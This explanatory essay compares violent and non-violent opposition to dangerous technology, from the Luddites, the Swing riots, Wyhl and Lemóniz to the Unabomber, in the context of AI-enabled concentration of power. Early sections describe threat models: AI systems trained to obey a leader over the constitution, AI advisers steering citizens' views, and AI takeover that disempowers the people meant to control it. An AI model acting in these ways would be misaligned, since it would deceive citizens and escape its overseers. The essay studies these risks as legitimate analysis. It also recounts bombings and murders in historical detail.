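# Violent and non-violent resistance to dangerous technology, and the dispute over how to oppose AI-enabled concentration of power

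## What is the danger, and which responses are being compared?

AI-enabled concentration of power occurs when artificial intelligence lets a small group of people hold large, unchecked power over everyone else. The group might be the executives of one company, the leaders of a government, or some of each. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing a career, the researcher Rose Hadshar describes power today as unequal but still fairly spread out. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as one per cent of it. Hadshar fears a far more unequal world in which a handful of people make the important decisions, even though elections may continue.

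People who share this fear disagree about how to act on it. Most favour public education, alliances, votes and peaceful protest. A few opponents of AI have threatened or attempted to destroy property or hurt people, as some opponents of new machinery did two centuries ago. People were arguing about whether such acts could ever help long before computers existed.

### Three routes to concentrated power

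Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. People can refuse, so anyone with a monstrous plan has had to persuade many others to go along with it. Hadshar argues that AI systems able to do most human work would remove this limit for whoever controlled the best of them, and would take away the leverage ordinary people now have through their labour. She describes three routes to this concentration of power.

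In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize control of an existing institution. A president might have the army's AI systems trained to obey the president personally instead of the constitution, and then cancel the next election. Human soldiers might refuse to enforce the cancellation, but these systems would enforce it. This could work even if only part of the army were automated, because coups have succeeded with very few troops when everyone else believed the outcome was already decided. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

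Economic forces could also concentrate power without anyone seizing it. Governments now depend on taxes from working citizens, which gives them a selfish reason to keep those citizens healthy and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI companies came to supply most of the revenue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar compares this with states that live off oil. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 90 per cent of state revenue in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats it as private wealth, and about 70 per cent in the Gulf monarchies. Norway has oil and a healthy democracy. This may be because its institutions were strong enough before the money came, or because oil supplies only about 30 per cent of its revenue. The second explanation would be worrying for democracies in an economy that ran almost entirely on AI.

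The remaining route is interference with what people can know, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference. It can stop people from organising to keep their power by hiding that they are losing it. In her hypothetical example, two AI companies want to merge and would then control 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. Citizens ask their AI advisers whether the merger is a good idea. Most of the advisers run on models made by the two companies, and they give persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest.

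Hadshar thinks the routes would probably combine, since money buys influence over information and confusion makes a power grab easier. Experts disagree about which route matters most. The outcome is also uncertain, because rival companies might stay close in ability, governments might tax and redistribute the gains, and most people who are powerful today would lose if one small group pulled ahead.

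### How this differs from a takeover by AI

A separate fear is that AI systems will take control. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat AI takeover and human takeover as separate problems in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges of very rapid AI progress. In an AI takeover, systems smarter than people pursue goals that conflict with human interests and disempower the humans meant to control them. In a human takeover, people seize power using AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. Perfectly obedient AI would prevent an AI takeover but might increase the risk of tyranny, because a dictator with a loyal automated army no longer needs supporters who could desert.

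The two dangers overlap in practice, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many scenarios would involve some of both. Campaigners also link them because the same companies and the same rapid progress give rise to both fears, and a campaign that addresses both can recruit more widely. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, groups the 33 principles in its *Statement of shared principles on AI* under five themes, including keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentration of power. Stop AI, a protest group founded in San Francisco in 2024, cites human extinction, mass unemployment and the permanent end of democracy together in its case for banning AI that is more capable than people.

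Some remedies address both AI takeover and concentration of power. Independent audits that look for hidden goals in an AI system, for example, could expose goals the system developed itself or goals an executive planted there. Other remedies can reduce one danger while increasing another. A single developer with no rivals would have less reason to cut corners on safety, which might lower the risk of AI takeover, but it would also hold the monopoly that opponents of concentrated power fear. Sharing advanced AI widely weakens that monopoly but may put dangerous abilities into more hands. Government supervision makes it harder for a company to seize power but can make it easier for officials to do so. Someone who asks how to resist "dangerous AI" therefore has to say which danger they mean. Much of the recent AI protest has come from groups that mainly fear extinction, so its record bears only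 indirectly on concentration of power.

### The range of responses

*Education*, the mildest response, means telling people about the danger so that they can judge it for themselves. ControlAI, a British campaign group, hired a blimp to fly over an international summit on AI safety in 2023, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

*Coalition-building* brings together people who may agree on little else. The Future of Life Institute attempts this in its principles, which combine appeals to the good of the family and of the American worker with criminal liability for AI executives in cases of egregious harm.

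*Elections and lawmaking* turn opinion into rules. ControlAI prefers this approach to demonstrations. According to Transformer, ControlAI's most notable achievement is getting British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement about the extinction risk from AI.

*Lawful protest* adds public pressure. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to halt development of the most powerful systems. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported for the magazine *Fortune* that PauseAI's separate American organisation prepared a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill in April 2026 and meetings with members of Congress. PauseAI rules out breaking the law, and its American director, Holly Elmore, told Goldman that she had expelled the future founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break it.

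Members of Stop AI chose *civil disobedience*, which is open, non-violent law-breaking meant to change a law or policy. On 22 February 2025 they chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting from the pavement a few feet away, but they refused, and officers cut the chain. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that in the first trial a jury found Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old member of the group, guilty on four counts, including trespass and unlawful assembly. She received 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven.

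The protesters planned to be arrested. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an essay by a supporter, explains that they meant to plead necessity, the legal defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm, and to show worried members of the public that they could act too. Kaufmyn's jury rejected this plea, even though Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence. Lawful protest and civil disobedience are both forms of *civil resistance*, organised political struggle without violence, which also includes strikes, boycotts and other refusals to cooperate.

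*Sabotage* is deliberate damage to property or machinery without targeting people. A familiar example is the Luddites, skilled English textile workers of the early nineteenth century. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, notes that they first sought negotiation and legal protection, and that some began smashing machines only after those efforts had repeatedly failed.

*Attacks on people* are the most extreme response. In April 2026, for example, someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a 20-year-old man was accused of the attack. Such an attack is *terrorism* when non-state actors direct violence at civilians to influence a wider audience. This definition excludes an assault in a private quarrel and the destruction of a machine in an empty workshop.

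People move between these responses in both directions, towards force and away from it. Stop AI had blocked a door, but after the conviction Kaufmyn said the group was turning from company executives towards the city's legislators, which is close to lobbying, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. In Goldman's article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who ask for regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

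### Is damage to property violence?

Hardy Merriman, president of the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, defined political violence for Harvard's Ash Center as violence meant to advance a political goal or send a political message. The definition makes the purpose clear, but "violence" itself is harder to define. Activists have argued for decades over whether it includes breaking a window or burning a machine.

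Those who say that destroying property isn't violence define violence by its harm to people. An activist's essay published by Common Dreams (2011), an American news site, defines bodily violence as coercing people through pain, injury or death, none of which a loom can suffer. On this view, people need a word for harm to human beings, and using the same word for murder and arson in an empty warehouse obscures the most important difference. The anarchist writer Gelderloos, in *No Kings, Just a Lot of Puppets*, would abandon the word altogether. He calls it useless if it groups together a nuclear bombing, the poisoning of a river and a rock thrown at a police officer. But his objection also applies to the narrow definition, which would still group together two other acts on his list, the murder of a child and an armed revolt against colonial invaders, because both injure people.

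The case for the wider meaning rests largely on the consequences of sabotage. A fire in a building that seems empty can kill someone inside. Owners and guards may use force to protect property, so a raid on machinery can end in a fight. Much of the public will also call the act violent whatever the saboteurs call it, and their movement will suffer for it. The American peace group CODEPINK includes a promise not to destroy any property in its definition of non-violence, and warns that even a small breach could seriously damage the movement.

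These are good reasons for a movement to forbid sabotage, but they do not show that breaking a machine is as wrong as breaking a person's arm. The term *political violence* can cover both if it means force against people, or destructive force against property, used for a political end. Anyone who makes a claim about political violence then has to say which kind they mean, since evidence about assassinations may have little bearing on the breaking of looms.

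Stop AI uses the wider meaning of violence, which includes damage to property. The group promises in its proposal, "We will never turn violent," and also pledges to condemn anyone who does. Under this rule, members may block a door but not smash it. Prosecutors and newspapers, however, will use their own definitions. The protesters at OpenAI kept to Stop AI's rule, but the San Francisco District Attorney still described the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters may endanger public safety.

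### Private violence and the enforcement of law

Governments also use force. Officers cut the chain at OpenAI's door, and a court sent Kaufmyn to jail. Any serious law on AI would also depend on force. Stop AI wants governments to shut down general-purpose AI models and to track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, which would require inspectors, courts and, as a last resort, police. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, therefore distinguishes lawful force by states from attacks by private individuals.

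The reason for the separation is that law, when it works properly, applies published rules to everyone and lets the accused respond. A private attacker acts as lawmaker, judge and police, and the target gets no hearing. Kaufmyn, by contrast, had a lawyer, a jury and an expert witness, and the judge dismissed one of the four counts on free-speech grounds.

When the state itself may be concentrating power, it is harder to judge whether a use of force is legitimate. A president with a personally loyal army might rewrite the laws and then keep every act within their letter. So although legality is good evidence that a use of force is legitimate, it cannot be the whole test. People who practise civil disobedience rely on this distinction between legality and legitimacy.

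The dispute concerns both whether a tactic works and whether it is permissible. Campaigners often answer these questions together, but a tactic could succeed and still be wrong, or be excusable and achieve nothing. PauseAI's *Protesters' Code of Conduct* calls violence the quickest way to undermine the group's message, which is a claim about results that evidence could in principle overturn. Amnesty International's *Civil Disobedience Toolkit* (2023) requires the organisation's acts of civil disobedience always to comply with the principle of non-violence, and a rule of that kind doesn't depend on how often non-violence succeeds.

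## What did earlier campaigns against machines and weapons achieve?

Opponents of dangerous technology have tried petitions, occupations, machine-breaking and murder. Some campaigns of each kind ended with the machine or weapon becoming less common, but that alone does not show that the campaign was the cause. Price changes, wars, court rulings and elections often happened at the same time.

### The Luddites, 1811 to 1817

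The Luddites of the English Midlands and North took their name from Ned Ludd, a probably mythical leader. Binfield (2004), their editor, shows that their complaints differed by region. In Nottinghamshire, framework knitters made stockings on frames that many of them rented from merchants called hosiers. They objected to wide frames, which produced cheap material that was cut and sewn into shoddy stockings, and to hosiers who hired workers without the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. In Yorkshire, croppers trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and a new machine let less skilled people do the same job. In Lancashire, steam-powered looms pushed down weavers' wages. The war with Napoleon had also closed export markets, and food was expensive. Binfield thinks these pressures hurt textile workers more than machinery did, but machines were the easiest target.

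On 11 March 1811, after a peaceful gathering in Nottingham, knitters smashed frames in the nearby village of Arnold. By the following February, the Luddites had broken about a thousand machines, at a cost of £6,000 to £10,000, according to The Victorian Web. Most Luddite action was sabotage, but the movement also threatened and hurt people. *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters* (Roberts, 2017) found that just under a quarter of the reported incidents in the region were not frame-breaking, and that half of those were arson. In Yorkshire, George Mellor and other Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, in April 1812.

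The government responded with spies and 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal and Spain in 1808. In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made destroying a stocking frame punishable by death. In January 1813 a special court at York sent seventeen men to be hanged, three of them for Horsfall's murder. The authorities were less successful in Lancashire, where dozens of accused Luddites were acquitted and the Crown offered pardons to men who swore an oath of loyalty.

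Some of the knitters nevertheless got part of what they wanted. Roberts reports that frame-breaking stopped in the summer of 1811 mainly because the hosiers under attack agreed to restore the old rates of pay. Hosiers in Derby gave in little more than a week after the attacks reached their county. But talks in December 1811 failed to bring a general return to earlier wages and frame rents, and the attacks continued through the winter.

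The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) used these concessions in *The machine breakers* to argue that machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot" rather than a blind and hopeless protest against progress. Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike funds, so an employer could often replace anyone who stopped work, but a replacement could produce nothing on a broken frame. On Hobsbawm's account, the Midlands Luddites broke old and new frames alike to force employers to negotiate, not to resist new machinery. In his earlier examples, weavers who rioted in the west of England in 1726 and 1727 obtained a collective agreement with Parliament's approval, and Northumberland miners who burned pit machinery in the 1740s won a large wage rise. As late as 1829, a colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think wages could fall without endangering the mines.

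Hobsbawm concludes that riot was at least as effective as any other method such workers had before national trade unions, but adds that this "is not to claim much". He gives examples of employers giving way after riots, but does not count the riots that failed. Roberts doubts that trade unionism explains what happened in the villages, where knitters had weak unions and used older methods of rural protest, including arson and the theft of arms.

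Trade and food prices may also explain why the riots began and ended. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, notes that the main waves of machine-breaking coincided with economic crises. Binfield attributes the end of Luddism to repression, cheaper food, the lifting of wartime trade restrictions, and some concessions on wages and the use of machines. Wages might have recovered with trade even without the machine-breaking. This explains the quick surrender in Derby less well, because trade did not recover in a week. Attacks on property could therefore win concessions from small local employers, but they did little to keep machines out for good. Hobsbawm's best example of delay in the cloth trade comes from Wiltshire, where cloth-finishers rioted in 1802. According to an 1816 petition, Trowbridge had no finishing machines during the war, but by then their number was increasing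 every day.

### The Swing riots, 1830 to 1832

Farm labourers began a much larger wave of unrest in Kent in August 1830. They wanted higher wages and an end to threshing machines, and some also wanted lower tithes, the payments that farmers owed to the Church. Threatening letters were signed "Captain Swing", the name of an invented avenger. *Captain Swing* (Randall, 2009) cites local historians' count of 3,283 incidents, including 1,292 cases of arson and 539 of breaking threshing machines. The army put down the riots. Courts passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried out, and the government transported 481 people to Australia.

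Threshing, the separation of grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income before machines arrived. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and matched the results to riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one.

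This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who feared a riot might have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or some other feature of a parish might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which influenced where farmers bought machines but should not have affected riots in any other way. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had half as many machines as parishes with none, and far fewer riots. Soil type had no such link with unrest before 1830, when machines were less common, which makes it more likely that the machines were responsible.

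Their estimate based on soil is 6.4 to 6.6 additional riots for each additional machine, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure can't be taken literally, because the data contain about 600 machines, and six riots for each would exceed the roughly 3,000 riots recorded. Most machines never appeared in a newspaper, so each recorded machine probably stands for several others. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertised one. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In the simple comparison, the effect was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work.

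Machines helped to cause the riots, and Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers who rioted were the most effective machine-breakers of all. They soon lost their wage gains, but threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". The abstract of a working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. This result deserves less weight because the main text of the published article does not repeat it.

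The labourers may have succeeded partly because farmers had their own doubts about the machines. Labour was cheap, and the machines did not always pay. Hobsbawm cites an official in Wiltshire who reported that some farmers had put their machines out for the rioters to destroy, and the Home Secretary rebuked magistrates who recommended that farmers stop using them. Rioters can end the use of a technology more easily when its owners are partly inclined to give it up. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can say how much of the result was due to the labourers and how much to reluctant employers.

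The riots may also have changed the constitution. At the time, no more than three per cent of English people could vote, and some almost empty villages sent members to Parliament while large industrial cities sent none. The Whig party wanted limited reform, which the Tories opposed. The riots peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing to test whether fear of revolution made voters more willing to share power.

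Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared the 1831 election results in constituencies with many and few riots nearby, allowing for how each had voted in 1826 and its earlier support for reform. Each additional riot went with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won. That share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. On this estimate, they credit the riots with about half of the increase, though their own figures suggest closer to two-fifths.

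Aidt and Franck checked whether voters near the riots were already turning towards reform. They found that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, and that riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. They also estimated the effect from each constituency's travel time to Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began, because the riots spread from there along the roads. This second estimate is about five times larger and would account for the entire swing. It relies on the assumption that distance from Sevenoaks affected votes only through the riots, which is a strong one for a village so close to London, although they allowed for each constituency's links with the capital.

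Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* reaches a different result for members of Parliament. It examines the vote of 22 March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 votes to 301. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced MPs more than violence did. Urban riots had some effect and rural ones had none. The two results are compatible because most MPs did not live in the constituencies they represented, whereas the voters had seen the fires themselves. The vote was so close that the bill might have fallen without the peaceful campaign, and without the riots it might later have failed for lack of a majority.

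Even if the riots did help reform, they did not help the rioters much. The labourers had not organised to demand the vote, and the Great Reform Act of 1832 did not give it to them. It extended the vote to better-off householders and tenants, and voters still made up only four to six per cent of the population. The Whigs who passed the act had also sent the troops. Aidt and Franck argue that voters accepted a small reform to draw middle-class critics away from a possible revolution. They stress that the election was only one of five obstacles to the bill, and that without the riots Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself eventually, but not in 1832.

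### The campaign against nuclear testing, 1954 to 1963

The movement against nuclear tests relied mainly on education, coalitions and lawful pressure. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and a crew member died that September. Officials assured the public that fallout from tests was too weak to harm people far away. Campaigners wanted to show how far the fallout travelled, and then to end the tests.

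Strontium-90, one of the dangerous substances in fallout, behaves in the body like calcium. It passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and other residents of St Louis began the Baby Tooth Survey, which involved parents in the research by asking them to send in their children's milk teeth. It eventually collected about 320,000. A tooth takes up strontium mainly while it is forming, so teeth from children born in different years provided a record of fallout over time. The survey's director, the physician Louise Reiss, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising in the teeth of children born as nuclear testing increased in the 1950s.

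In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. Other groups organised marches and lobbied politicians. That year a small crew also tried to sail a boat, the *Golden Rule*, into the American test zone, and American authorities jailed them. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and demanded the names of people who had gathered signatures, but he refused. The governments also made concessions by suspending tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the others followed.

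In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It largely solved the problem of fallout from their tests, but it did not stop the arms race. Underground testing remained legal, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign, and they continued to test in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

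Diplomacy, rather than public pressure, may explain the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both superpowers, and both wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. They could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance, but a ban on underground tests seemed to require inspections, on which they could not agree. This would explain why they banned atmospheric tests but not underground ones. Public fear of fallout would also explain that choice, so the treaty's terms do not show which mattered more. Personal links between campaigners and governments are better evidence of the campaign's influence. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped to found a leading American campaign against testing, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and then helped organise public support for ratification. The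 Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Public pressure probably made an agreement more attractive and easier to ratify, but the campaign's success depended on both governments already having their own reasons to agree.

### The occupation at Wyhl, 1975

In the early 1970s the government of Baden-Württemberg, in West Germany, backed a plan for a nuclear power station at Wyhl, a village on the Rhine. Local winegrowers feared that mist from the cooling towers would damage their vines, and other residents feared radiation. They petitioned and went to court, but work began in February 1975. The next day local people walked onto the site and stopped the work.

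Police removed the first occupiers two days later with water cannon. On 23 February about 28,000 people came to protest, and many pushed past the barriers, reoccupied the site and stayed for about eight months. Farmers, students and people from across the French border built a meeting house in the woods and held lectures on energy and the environment. The state government chose to negotiate with the occupiers instead of clearing the site a second time.

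The occupiers left, but the legal cases went on. An administrative court blocked construction in 1977 because the design lacked enough protection against a burst reactor vessel. A higher court reversed that decision in 1982, and tens of thousands of people protested again. The following year the state's premier said the plant was not needed for the time being. It was never built, and the site became a nature reserve.

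Lower forecasts of electricity demand are the main alternative explanation for why the state abandoned Wyhl. In 1975 the previous premier had warned that the lights would go out by the end of the decade without the plant. That did not happen, because electricity use grew more slowly than planners had expected. But Baden-Württemberg still completed new reactors at Philippsburg and Neckarwestheim in the 1980s, so weak demand cannot fully explain the decision. Most likely, the occupation and the court cases delayed construction at Wyhl until the economic argument for it had weakened, though they did not stop nuclear power elsewhere in the state.

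### Lemóniz, 1972 to 1984

The nuclear plant at Lemóniz, on the Basque coast of Spain, is the strongest of these cases for the view that violence can work. Construction of two 930-megawatt reactors began in 1972, only ten miles from Bilbao. Arozamena Ayala and Ramirez de Okariz describe the plant in *Lemóniz nuclear power plant* as the symbol of anti-nuclear opposition in the Basque Country. Citizens' committees and local councils opposed it by political means, while ETA, an armed organisation fighting for an independent Basque state, attacked the plant and its workers.

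In March 1978 an ETA bomb at the Lemoniz nuclear plant killed two workers, Andrés Guerra and Alberto Negro. Auñamendi Encyclopedia's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant* reports that ETA's growing role split the anti-nuclear movement, as some opponents withdrew and others came to favour armed struggle. In June 1979 a Spanish Civil Guard officer shot dead a young protester, Gladys del Estal, at an anti-nuclear demonstration in Navarre. Later that month a second bomb killed another worker at the plant.

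The peaceful movement remained strong despite this division. In March 1980, according to the Auñamendi Encyclopedia, 233 elected officials from 101 municipalities met in Bilbao and demanded a halt to the work. They agreed to boycott the power company, Iberduero, to refuse to pay its bills, and to call a general strike if uranium reached the plant. In June the Basque Parliament approved a referendum on Lemóniz.

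Before anyone could vote, ETA kidnapped the plant's chief engineer, José María Ryan, on 29 January 1981 and gave the authorities a week to demolish the plant. A large crowd marched through Bilbao on 6 February to ask for his release, and his body was found that night. Basque workers responded with the first general strike against ETA. Iberduero suspended the work while it waited for a political decision. On 5 May 1982 ETA murdered Ángel Pascual Múgica, the director of the project. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported at the time that the $1.5 billion plant was practically finished and that threats had driven employees from their jobs, but the reactors never opened.

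The argument that violence worked at Lemóniz rests mainly on the order of events. The company had almost completed a very expensive plant, and years of peaceful opposition had not persuaded it to stop. It suspended work within days of Ryan's murder, and the second murder came during attempts to revive the project. The Auñamendi Encyclopedia concludes that violence achieved what popular pressure had not. The killings were terrorism, and they gave engineers a reason to leave that no march or petition could have given them. The case is evidence against the claim that violence against a technology never works.

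Spain's wider retreat from nuclear power is the best alternative explanation for the final decision. WISE's *25 Years Ago*, from an anti-nuclear network, reports that in 1975 the government planned 35,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1992. The national energy plan of 1984 limited Spain to ten reactors and cancelled seven others, only two of them at Lemóniz. The government also stopped two partly built reactors at Valdecaballeros, in the south-west, where ETA had killed nobody. Lemóniz might therefore have closed even if ETA had not attacked it. The mass movement might also have won its referendum, or made the plant too costly to run by refusing to pay for its electricity.

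These causes are difficult to separate because each affected the others. ETA's attacks may have made the government more willing to adopt the moratorium, and broad opposition to the plant made it harder to defend after the murders. Violence was probably the immediate reason that work stopped in 1981 and 1982. It is much less clear whether violence was necessary, because the peaceful campaign was gaining support in elected institutions and the moratorium came only two years after the last murder. ETA's attacks at Lemóniz killed five people, divided the movement and pre-empted a public vote. ETA dissolved in 2018 without achieving its main aim, an independent Basque state.

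### How much weight the comparison can bear

Five well-known cases cannot show how often peaceful or violent methods succeed. People remember Wyhl because the occupiers won, and few outside Germany remember the many marches that changed nothing. The Brokdorf reactor in northern Germany opened in 1986 despite large peaceful demonstrations and violent clashes with the police from 1976 onwards. Replacing Wyhl with Brokdorf would make opposition to nuclear power look much less successful. Comparing hundreds of campaigns can reduce this problem, although researchers still have to decide which campaigns to group together.

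The Derby hosiers' surrender and the halt at Lemóniz count against the claim that force never achieves anything, while Wyhl and the test ban show that governments and companies sometimes yield without it. None of these cases shows what would have happened if the same people had chosen the other method. It is impossible to know, for example, whether Lemóniz would have been halted without ETA.

The campaigns also had different aims. The knitters wanted a fair rate for stockings, and the winegrowers at Wyhl wanted one nuclear plant built elsewhere. Both aims were narrower than stopping a technology everywhere, which none of the five campaigns achieved. The test ban came closest to a worldwide limit because very few governments had nuclear weapons and each could detect the others' tests in the atmosphere.

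The violent cases also depended on organisation or numbers. Swing involved thousands of labourers across dozens of counties. ETA had years of experience as an underground army and could credibly threaten to kill the next engineer. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, had no such organisation, so Lemóniz, even on the most favourable reading, provides little evidence of what a lone attacker could achieve.

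## What did the Unabomber do, what did he argue, and what came of it?

Theodore Kaczynski, working alone, mailed or planted 16 bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. He also wrote a 35,000-word argument for destroying industrial society, which *The Washington Post* printed after he promised to stop killing if it was published. His journals and letters survive, so we can compare his aims with the results.

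### Seventeen years of attacks

Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16 and earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan. At 25 he became the youngest assistant professor in the history of the University of California, Berkeley, but he resigned in 1969 without giving a reason. In 1971 he moved to Montana to live off the land in a cabin he had built, which had no electricity or running water. From 1975 he sabotaged nearby developments.

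In 1978 he turned to attacks on people. The FBI called the case UNABOM because the early targets were universities and airlines, and journalists made this "the Unabomber". His bombs often hurt people he had not targeted. The first injured a campus police officer. In 1982 Janet Smith, a secretary at Vanderbilt University, was severely burned when she opened a parcel meant for a professor. A bomb on an airliner in 1979 forced an emergency landing, and twelve passengers suffered smoke inhalation.

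Kaczynski's first fatal attack, in December 1985, killed Hugh Scrutton, the 38-year-old owner of a computer shop in Sacramento. He stopped for six years after an attack in 1987. In a single week of June 1993, he maimed Charles Epstein, a geneticist, and David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. In December 1994 he killed Thomas Mosser, an executive at the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, and later wrote that he had chosen Mosser for helping to repair Exxon's image after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Gilbert Murray, president of the California Forestry Association, a timber industry lobby, died in April 1995 when he opened a parcel addressed to his predecessor. None of the three men Kaczynski killed did research on the technologies he wanted to stop.

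### Publishing under threat

In June 1995 Kaczynski sent his manuscript to *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. He offered to give up terrorism if one of them printed it and threatened to kill again if they refused. *The New York Times* pointed out on the day of publication that the offer did not necessarily cover damage to property, so he was keeping the option of sabotage. The publisher of *Penthouse*, a pornographic magazine, offered to print the manuscript instead. Kaczynski replied that *Penthouse* was less respectable and that, if it printed the manuscript, he would reserve the right to kill once more.

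The case against publishing was that it would reward murder and might encourage others to try the same thing, and that no one could hold Kaczynski to his promise. The Attorney General, Janet Reno, and the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, recommended publishing because it might save lives and a reader might recognise the author. Gelernter, whose right hand and right eye the bomb had permanently damaged, was torn. In a passage from his memoir *Drawing Life* (1997) that Wired later reprinted, he wrote that he would have told the newspapers not to publish, and that he was glad they had not asked him.

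The *Post* printed the whole text on 19 September 1995 as a separate supplement, and the two newspapers shared the cost. Linda Patrik, the wife of Kaczynski's brother David, suspected that Ted had written it. David doubted this until he compared the text with old family letters and found the same turns of phrase. He then went to the FBI. The FBI, which had at one stage been looking for an aircraft mechanic, arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on 3 April 1996. The investigation was by then the longest and most expensive in the FBI's history.

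Publication therefore worked as Reno and Freeh had hoped. But it is weak evidence for giving in to such threats, because success depended on a long text in a distinctive style and a brother willing to report his suspicions. No one knows whether Kaczynski would have kept his word, either. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi (2023) notes that Kaczynski sent no more bombs after publication, but he was arrested less than seven months later, and agents found a finished bomb in his cabin.

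Kaczynski wanted to use his trial to spread his views. His lawyers wanted to plead insanity to save him from execution, which would have presented those views as symptoms of an illness. When the judge refused to let him represent himself, he pleaded guilty to every charge. He received several consecutive life sentences in 1998. He killed himself in prison in June 2023, when he was 81 and ill with cancer.

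### From the power process to revolution

Kaczynski signed *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) as "FC", for "Freedom Club", and wrote as "we", although there is no evidence that he worked with anyone. His argument starts from the psychological claim that people need goals that take effort to reach, and need to reach a fair number of them. Most people also need to direct the effort themselves, alone or in a small group. Kaczynski calls this the *power process*. He imagines a man who can have anything by wishing for it, and predicts that the man will enjoy himself at first, then grow bored, and may end up depressed.

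Kaczynski argues that people in simple societies met this need by finding food and shelter, which was hard but usually possible. Industrial society, he says, has made survival easy for most people, who need only hold a job that mainly demands obedience. It has also created dangers that individuals can do nothing about, such as a badly run nuclear plant. He thinks this leaves too few goals that are both difficult and attainable, and he blames that shortage for much of the depression, anxiety and aimlessness of modern life.

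People fill the gap with *surrogate activities*, goals they set themselves mainly to have something to pursue. Kaczynski's test is whether someone would feel seriously deprived without the goal if they instead had to spend most of their energy on staying alive, in varied and interesting ways. If not, the goal is a surrogate. His example is Emperor Hirohito of Japan, who studied marine biology. He also counts scientific research in general as a surrogate activity. This is the most important case for his argument, because it implies that scientists will carry on for the satisfaction of the work whether or not the results are good for anyone.

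Kaczynski's test doesn't show that an activity is artificial, because a person absorbed in one worthwhile thing may not miss another. By the same test, most music, scholarship and help for strangers would count as substitutes for hunting. He also offers little evidence that people in earlier societies were psychologically healthier, though his whole diagnosis depends on that comparison.

Kaczynski also attacks "leftists" at length. He regards them as people who feel powerless and look for strength in mass movements, or who are *oversocialised*, meaning they have absorbed society's moral rules so thoroughly that they feel shame when they break them. He wanted a movement against technology to exclude them because he thought they would use technology for their own causes.

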